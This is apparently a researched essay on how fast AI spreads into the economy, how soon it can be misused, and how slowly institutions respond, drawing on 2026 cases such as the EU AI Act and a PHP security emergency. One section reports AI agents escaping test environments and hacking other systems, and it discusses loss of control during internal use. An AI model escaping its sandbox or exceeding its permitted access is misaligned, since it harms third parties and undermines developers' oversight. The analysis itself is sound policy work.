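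"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason new AI capabilities are slow to come into use, because a complex model can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the variables it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That variable is very useful for identifying sepsis in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it. But in a live case, a warning that depends on the prescription comes after the doctor has already suspected the disease.

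Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to extend it to new uses of AI. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

Language models are more flexible than the sepsis tool, but Narayanan says an AI agent can't yet be general-purpose, do high-stakes work and run without supervision all at once. A general-purpose agent can help a doctor who checks its answers, or sort holiday photos unsupervised. A hospital that wants a system to act on patients without supervision still needs one built and tested for that purpose.

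Adoption also looks slower when measured in hours. A survey found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20 percent. But most people used AI so rarely that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Chatbots were also free to try, whereas personal computers were expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC, depending on the measure.

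### The reply that the boldest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its systems and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the case. The Project cites a 2024 study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

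It also does not accept that fear of errors slows everyone down. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took Grok offline, then brought it back, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

The team also doubts that hours of use are the right measure. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it transformed retail. A government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session and affect world trade.

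The forecast depends mainly on three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. This was more than a year earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. The forecasters concede that factories face more obstacles, especially where they need robots.

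Second Thoughts adds that competition could spread bold behaviour. Start-ups, countries with light regulation, or companies that ignore the rules (as Uber ignored taxi laws) might drive more careful rivals out of business.

Much of this dispute arises because each side has a different effect in mind. National productivity is an average, so it barely changes when one hospital adopts AI aggressively or when a doctor consults a chatbot twice a week. But a single army or AI company can affect people who never adopted AI themselves. Estimates of economic growth are therefore better based on the average user, and estimates of danger on the most aggressive one.

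### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that the estimates count different things. The consulting firm McKinsey asks people whether their organisation regularly uses AI, and over a third of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp counts the US business customers that bought an AI product in a given month, so its figure excludes free tools but includes unused subscriptions.

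*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the bureau's results by firm size, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the figures for health care and for all businesses.

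| Who was asked or observed | When | Share using or buying AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Nearly nine in ten | Benaich |
| Executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Ramp's US business customers | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees | October 2026 (average of six surveys) | 40.7% | Willison |
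| US health care and social assistance businesses | Early October 2026 | 27.6% | Kent Applied |
| All US businesses | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |

The Census figure is the best guide to AI use among businesses in general. It rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025, so about one American business in 14 started using AI within a year. Use in health care rose faster, from 18.1 percent, but this is weak evidence against the claim that high-stakes sectors move slowly, because the question covers every business function. A clinic that uses AI only to write appointment reminders counts as a user.

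Census data on businesses' AI use are hard to compare over time because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent of businesses said yes. When it broadened the question, the figure jumped to about 18 percent. On October 19, 2026 it changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so a sudden change in the next few surveys could come from the new wording.

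### How many hours AI saves

Hours of use are a better guide to economic effects than the number of users. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. AI assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours and saved 2.2 percent. If users work average hours, they save an average of a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

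In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of hours saved rose by about a third between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. Over the same period, the longest time horizon in METR's data rose from about 1 hour to about 12. This is some of the best evidence for the normal-technology view, because capabilities grew many times faster than their effect on ordinary work.

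The same data allow a rough forecast. The share of hours saved has been rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it will reach 10 percent in the early 2040s. If it instead keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach 10 percent around the end of 2031. Seven quarters of data are too few to choose between those dates, but even the earlier one is well after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be fully automated.

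The survey relies on workers' estimates of the time they save, and METR's trial with programmers found that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. It asks how many extra hours they would have needed without AI, and the top answer is "more than 4". This doesn't distinguish someone who saved 5 hours from someone who saved 50, so the survey could miss very large gains among the boldest users.

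Those users do seem far ahead. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In most occupations some people use AI, but fewer than half do, even among people doing very similar work. In the physical, life and social sciences, the share of hours that AI assists rose from 3.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.1 percent a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. The series is noisy, since the share had been 12.7 percent a quarter earlier. AI companies are further ahead still, since OpenAI's agents already run for more workdays than its researchers work. A company like that would hardly affect an average for the whole economy.

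### Jobs and productivity

Few firms have changed their staffing because of AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports two rounds of Census questions. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, and 2.6 percent said it had reduced it. Two years later, when many more businesses used AI, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent. Yotzov and colleagues also found that about nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut jobs by 0.7 percent over the next three.

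Layoff figures may miss AI's effects on employment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), cites early evidence that AI affects young workers because firms hire fewer of them. If AI does the simple tasks, beginners may also lose the chance to learn on the job. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews recent studies and finds claims of harm to particular groups premature.

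AI's effect on even a single occupation can be hard to judge. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named translators among the few workers who had suffered substantial job losses. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable, although AI had been almost as good as people at translation for nearly a decade. He thinks people translate more when translation is cheaper. He sees the same pattern among radiologists, whose numbers have grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that the profession would nearly disappear.

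American productivity has been growing well, but AI may have little to do with it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth at 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* concluded in March 2026 that the national figures had begun to show gains from AI, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

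The survey of hours suggests why economists can disagree about this. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share of hours saved rose by about 0.4 percentage points. Even if workers turned all the extra time into output, AI would have added only about 0.4 points to annual productivity growth. An effect that small could be real but impossible to distinguish from normal variation.

Some of the time AI saves probably never becomes output, since a programmer who finishes early may still have to wait for a review. Soto and colleagues looked for a widening gap between industries heavily exposed to AI, such as finance, and less exposed ones, such as construction. Productivity grows faster in the exposed industries, but the trends have been fairly steady. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that executives perceive larger gains than their firms'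 figures show.

Overall, the 2026 data support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economic effects of present AI. They do not test the AI Futures Project's main claim, which is about strong AGI, because both teams expected AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.

### How soon attackers get capable models

Adoption data are of little use for estimating how soon a capability will be misused because, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, an attacker does not have to reorganise anything. The delay before misuse is the time until an attacker can get hold of a capable model, plus the time the rest of the attack takes.

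The easiest way to access a model is through an AI company's own service, where the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. These controls don't apply to a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced). Anyone with suitable computers can run such a copy and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

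A company can keep a dangerous capability away from attackers for, at most, roughly as long as open-weight models lag the best closed ones. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call open-weight models "only months behind". They put the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available at a few months at most when they also count access through companies' services. They also think rival states can match the leading models within months.

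If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, an open-weight model three months behind the leader would have a horizon just over half as long, and one six months behind would have a horizon just under a third as long. These differences are moderate, and the open model would soon reach the level that caused concern. If time horizons doubled every month, a model three months behind would have an eighth of the leader's horizon, but defenders would still have only three months to prepare for what the leader can do now.

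The lag is an estimate for models in general, so it could be longer or shorter for a particular skill. It could also change. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough in cheaper training could undermine any policy that relies on keeping models out of reach.

Few Americans use open models yet. Carollo and colleagues cite rates below 6 percent both among consumers who use AI and among the businesses in Ramp's data, although open models have recently gained a lot of ground on platforms for sophisticated users. Such low use would limit their effect on productivity, but it hardly limits misuse, since a criminal group needs only one copy.

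### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Access alone does not determine the damage, because defenders can use the same models and may gain more from them than attackers do.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of strange inputs to see which ones make it fail. Fuzzers and similar tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them for free. They became standard in defence, rather than a great help to criminals, because defenders could use them too, had better access to the systems they were testing and had money to develop the tools further.

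The early internet worms are a less comforting precedent. Attackers had a large advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might shift the balance toward attackers again.

Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the company that makes the program can fix 30 a month. If the company gets the model three months before attackers do, it can fix 90 of the flaws in time. But a hospital that uses the program and installs no updates for a year still has all 100. Because organisations can benefit so unequally from the same head start, the average state of defence is a poor guide to the worst cases.

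After a fuzzer finds a flaw, a person still has to work out how to exploit it, break in and move through the network. AI agents can do some of that work too, which limits the comparison with fuzzers. If attackers were previously short of skilled people, agents could help them more than earlier tools did. Defenders gain labour as well, but many of the organisations at risk, such as schools and small public agencies, have few staff who could use it.

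Biological attacks would probably take longer than cyberattacks. AI may make some information easier to find, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that manuals don't fully explain. Each step takes time and gives the authorities a chance to intervene. The few months by which open-weight models trail the leading models may therefore be only a small part of the delay before a biological attack, although they are most of the delay before a cyberattack.

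### Harm before release

Loss of control could begin inside an AI company without any delay for adoption, because the company is the first user of its own model. It may give the model access to code, computing power and internal networks months before customers can use it.

Events in 2026 count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harms arise mainly when people deploy AI. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. This happened without anyone buying the agents, building a product around them or reorganising an office to use them.

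The incidents are good evidence that AI can cause harm before it is released. They are much weaker evidence that people are about to lose control of AI permanently, because both companies found out what their agents had done and could report it. An agent can also break out of a test because it is pursuing its task too single-mindedly, without aiming to escape human oversight.

A defender of the normal-technology view could reply that testing an agent with real tools is already a small deployment, and that ordinary precautions apply. Second Thoughts lists precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including giving an AI only the abilities its job requires, monitoring it, building in automatic cut-offs and using simpler, more trusted AI to supervise it. It also quotes one of them as expecting "strong business incentives against out-of-control AI".

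Companies have an incentive to take precautions because they don't want their own models to damage their systems, but this incentive is probably weaker before release than after it. Customers can complain about a faulty product or leave, whereas people outside the company may not know that a test is taking place, even though it may harm them. The company therefore has to put precautions in place before the first test, when it knows least about what the model can do.

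The period of internal use before release matters more when progress is faster. If a company uses each model internally for four months before releasing it, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the model its staff use has about twice the time horizon of the one the public can examine. With a doubling time of one month, the difference would be 16-fold.

The two sides' expectations differ most for economic change and loss of control:

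| Effect | Delay on the normal-technology view | Delay on the loss-of-control view | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic change | Decades, because organisations have to rebuild their work around AI | Very short in AI companies, governments and armed forces; longer in factories, unless superintelligence removes the obstacles | In a year when METR's longest time horizon grew about twelvefold, the share of US work hours saved by AI grew by a third, according to FRED |
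| Misuse | A few months at most until capable models are widely available; the damage then depends on defences | Little or none once the boldest users have access | The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts open-weight models months behind; free tools for finding flaws ended up helping defenders |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Risk comes mainly with deployment, so precautions at that stage can limit it | None, because it can begin during training, testing or internal use | In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, but the companies detected and disclosed it |

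## Estimating how long institutions take to respond

Misuse can follow a new capability within months, and loss of control could begin even sooner. Whether a defence is ready by then depends on the institutional response time, which is the time from when a problem becomes visible to when a rule, standard or defence works. In recent cases, this has ranged from about ten weeks to more than 13 years.

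### Timing an institution

An institution's response usually has five stages, and most of them leave dates that an outsider can look up:

1. Noticing a problem. Someone with the power to act learns about it, for instance from an accident report or a complaint.
2. Deciding to act. A government proposes a bill, or an agency announces that it will write a rule.
3. Writing the rule. This stage ends when the legislature or agency adopts the text.
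4. Building the capacity to enforce it. The agency hires inspectors, and technical bodies write the tests that firms will have to pass.
5. Getting compliance. Firms and other people change what they do.

News reports usually give the time from bill to law, which covers little more than writing the rules. Suppose a regulator needs a year to notice a problem, six months to decide what to do, two years to write the rule and a year to hire inspectors, and firms need another year to comply. The full response takes five and a half years, and would still take about three and a half if AI could write the rule in a day.

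Stages can overlap, since an agency can start hiring before the final vote. The total time also depends on the chosen starting point, and people often disagree about when a problem became visible.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why the timing is often bad. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because firms have invested in the technology and customers depend on it.

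In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant and others described a related pacing problem, in which technology was accelerating while legislatures were gridlocked, agencies found it harder to make rules, and courts remained slow. As a result, some activities came under outdated rules and others under none.

One way to keep pace is to regulate sooner, but a legislature that acts early has to guess which harms will matter. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which was released the following year. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) collects several calls for earlier regulation, including advice from 2014 to regulate AI "early and often".

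Later writers dispute how severe the dilemma is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience refutes the extreme version, in which adequate control is impossible. Regulation often falls behind and then catches up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. Estimated annual deaths in the United States from the pollution of coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened, but thousands of people were still dying each year four decades after the Clean Air Act of 1970. By the article's standard, catching up counts as success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

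The same article finds that control works best when people already understand how the harm happens, even if the technology is new. It has also worked for nuclear power and aviation, where failures are hard to predict but a fairly small number of competent operators build in several layers of protection. It works less well when the capability is diffuse and loosely defined. AI has features of all three cases. A lending model that discriminates causes a kind of harm bank examiners know well. A general-purpose model is a diffuse capability, but only a few companies train the leading ones, so an agency would have few places to inspect.

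Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's remedies. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, keeping several options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. Making these choices in advance shortens the response when something goes wrong. For example, a hospital with two software suppliers can switch to the second on the day the first one's software fails, whereas a hospital with only one has to wait for the repair.

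### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the member states agreed on the main points in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the proposal. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

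This took five years and three months from proposal to enforcement. For general-purpose models, a fairer starting point is November 2022, when ChatGPT made the issue hard to ignore. From then, the response took three years and eight months. Lawmakers agreed on rules in only about a year, partly because they could add them to a bill they were already negotiating. Most of the remaining time went on formal adoption and waiting periods they had written into the law.

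The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have taken longer. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that set out how firms can comply, so an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. According to The National Law Review, the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original 2026 deadline. If the new dates hold, the response will have taken between six and a half and seven and a half years from the proposal. The capacity stage caused the latest delay.

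### A ban within a year

The same amendment contains one of the EU's most quickly adopted AI rules, a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 to simplify the Act, and the proposal did not include the ban. Around the turn of the year, users of the chatbot Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. Lawmakers then added the ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and it began to apply on December 2, 2026.

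That is about 11 months after the scandal. The ban moved quickly because it covered a narrow practice that hardly anyone would defend, and because a suitable bill was already going through Parliament. But an app called DeepNude had offered the same service in June 2019. Measured from then, the response took almost seven and a half years, and most of that time passed before anyone decided to pass an EU-wide ban.

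### California and the United Nations

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

Counting from the first bill, the process of putting a law into effect took almost two years. Wiener introduced an earlier, more demanding bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report, published in June 2025, to expand SB 53. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 mostly makes companies publish documents of a kind that several already produced, so the state had little new capacity to build.

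International talks on autonomous weapons have only just moved past the second stage. The countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2013 to discuss the subject. Thirteen years later, on November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing rules, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement.

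| Response | Formal start | Text or fix adopted | In effect | Time from formal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 (enforcement) | 5 years 3 months |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | 2024; dates changed in 2026 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |
| EU ban on nudification apps | November 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 1 year |
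| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | November 2013 | Late 2028 at the earliest, on the current plan | Unknown | 13 years so far |
| PHP emergency fixes | August 11, 2026 | October 21, 2026 | When each operator updates | 71 days to the release |

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Software maintainers can respond much faster than legislatures, though they go through similar stages. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the delays.

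In 2024, a developer repairing a different flaw first noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to turn this into an attack. The security team worked on several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a shortage of staff.

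On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The PHP Foundation immediately made the problem its top security priority, and PHP released the fixes 71 days later.

By then attackers had already started. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the release. On October 20 the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif also accidentally published a video of its attack, and that PHP moved the release up by a day. The foundation accuses another company, Chainguard, of distributing the fix early, which let attackers study it while most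 users were still waiting for it.

After the release, every operator had to install the update. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the right package. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old for the project to patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

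Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass website hacks by October 30. But PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

The response took 71 days counting from the working attack, or about two years counting from the first signs. It may never be complete for perhaps half of the vulnerable systems.

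### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

The PHP case shows how fast maintainers can work when they drop almost everything else. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives a better idea of their normal pace. Anthropic and its partners use the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic reports some of what they find to open-source projects. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall preserves the figures from May (Openwall, 2026).

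| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, a figure repeated in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It also calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November but recorded just 15 more fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the 217 differs from the 629. The lower count covers findings that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed, while the higher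 one covers every finding for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk. The 15 may therefore reflect Anthropic's record-keeping as much as the speed of repairs, and 629 is the better measure of patching.

However, the backlog of 4,458 is not a count of dangerous flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Many reports are also recent. On the other hand, the dashboard leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own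 products.

AI has moved the bottleneck in software security from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* attributes this to a shortage of people to assess flaws, report them and develop patches. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that sign up for the new service can receive unreviewed reports, which saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to maintainers. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who try to reproduce every report before deciding whether it is valid. Between July and mid-October, they published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid,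 duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

AI can write patches too, but less reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the cause of the flaw. The sample is small, and the result may already be out of date because both companies have since released stronger models.

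Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's service checks every finding and includes evidence that maintainers can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He has an interest in promoting the service, which operates on a far smaller scale than Anthropic's.

### What makes institutions faster

A crisis mostly shortens the time it takes to decide. PHP's maintainers had known about the memory problem for about two years, and a working attack ended the argument within a day. The Grok scandal similarly sped up the decision to ban nudification apps. But relying on crises means that people have to suffer the harm, or at least see it coming, before anyone acts, and it doesn't help when the first failure is already catastrophic.

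How long an institution takes to respond also depends on its rule for making decisions. Suppose each member of a group has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is about 60 percent for ten members, but only 0.2 percent for 120 governments. A majority vote would almost certainly pass in both groups. Real governments do better than this because they can bargain, but the arithmetic helps to explain 13 years of talks about weapons. PHP's security team has begun changing its procedures so that a majority can decide.

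Legislatures can avoid repeating the whole process by delegating powers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The Commission can change that threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. This is much quicker than passing a new law, but it works only for matters that lawmakers thought to delegate, so the Commission cannot use it to regulate a danger that the Act leaves out.

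Standing expert bodies shorten the capacity stage because they exist before the emergency. The PHP Foundation created a new security team in May 2026 and hired another specialist in July, shortly before the August reports arrived. It says several people could not have worked on the problem full time without its funding. Expertise alone was not enough in 2024, when the maintainers understood the problem but could not choose a fix.

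Governments could also use AI to work faster. Britain has built a tool called Consult that sorts the public's replies to government consultations by theme, and first used it in 2025 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Reading thousands of replies is slow, so the tool may save considerable time. But much of an institution's response time is not spent reading or drafting. The AI Act took 63 months to get from proposal to the start of enforcement against general-purpose models, and 24 of those months came after the law was in force. Firms need some of that time to change their products, and citizens need time to read a proposal before they can object.

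AI can also add to the work. It is why PHP's team receives so many more reports than before. The team uses AI to validate reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision. Agencies would face the same problem if lobbyists used AI to submit ten times as many comments on each draft rule.

### The state-capacity problem

The economist Philippe Aghion worries less about the technology than about inertia in governments, regulators and schools, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*. Kapoor and Narayanan share some of this concern but expect institutions to manage AI by ordinary means.

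Kapoor and Narayanan rely heavily on resilience, which requires action by many more people than a restriction on a few AI companies would. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and that agencies would have to work together, build early-warning systems and quickly get information to the people who need it. They also concede that decades of accumulating veto points and procedures have "hobbled" the American state. Both sides of the AI debate support measures such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet Kapoor and Narayanan could not point to any concrete federal action on them.

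This admission is a problem for their own programme. They argue against relying on restrictions partly because keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation would gain a few months at most. If the government needs years to strengthen hospitals and power grids, those few months may be nearly all the protection they get, even though resilience would work in a country with a more capable government.

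Kapoor and Narayanan reply that presidential restrictions on AI companies would probably be more burdensome and less effective. Such restrictions are tempting because a president can impose them without waiting for Congress. But the government would need the capacity to license models and police open-weight ones, and the comparable system for nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy. Even if a president signed an order in a day, the government would still have to enforce it and companies would still have to comply.

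Some resilience also doesn't depend on the US government. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the 2024 audit that led to the first signs of the PHP problem, and a nonprofit foundation, AI companies and security firms did much of the later work. These groups could write a fix for everyone but couldn't install it on millions of servers. A school or small clinic with no technical staff may need public money or outside help to install it.

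## Comparing the speeds: when sectoral governance is enough

The EU's AI Act took about 40 months to get from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, and California's SB 53 took about nine from introduction to signature. If legislators began a law in December 2026, they would finish it around April 2030 at the European pace and around September 2027 at the Californian one. Meanwhile the time horizon of AI models would grow by this factor:

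growth = 2^(months the law takes ÷ months per doubling)

The table starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon measured so far for a public model, and uses both METR's November doubling time and the older one of seven months.

| Time to make the law | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.5 doublings, under sixfold, to about 150 hours (almost a working month) | 1.3 doublings, 2.4-fold, to about 66 hours |
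| 40 months | 11 doublings, about 2,200-fold, to about 60,000 hours (30 working years) | 5.7 doublings, about 50-fold, to about 1,400 hours (eight or nine working months) |

### Why 2,200-fold growth is not 2,200 times the harm

Kwa and colleagues designed the time horizon to compare AI's abilities with people's, and it does not measure harm. AI can already write a convincing phishing email, a job that takes a person minutes, so a horizon of 30 working years would add little to that threat. But if breaking into a certain bank takes a skilled person 40 hours, a single doubling from 27 hours to 54 would bring that task within the horizon, which could matter a great deal. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that for some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all would be transformative.

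Forty months is also a long time to extrapolate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but one could easily come before 2030.

Lawmakers also don't have to rewrite a rule each time AI's task horizon doubles. A ban on discriminatory lending applies to a lender's decisions whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a far more capable AI makes them. Rules that name a particular test or technical limit become outdated much faster. A law that required companies to test their models only on tasks of up to eight hours would already miss much of what the best models can do.

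It is more useful to ask when AI will make a particular harm practical. Suppose an attack requires a model with a 150-hour horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach that level in about nine months, just as the nine-month law is ready and 31 months before the 40-month law is. If horizons double every seven months, models will reach it in about 17 months, still 23 months before the 40-month law is ready.

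Ordinary work changes far more slowly. AI saved 2.2 percent of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026. After 40 months, that share would reach about 4 percent if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a year, or nearly 6 percent if it keeps growing by a third each year. In the time legislators took to write one law, time horizons could therefore grow 2,200-fold, while the hours AI saves would grow less than threefold.

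### Three problems to test in each future

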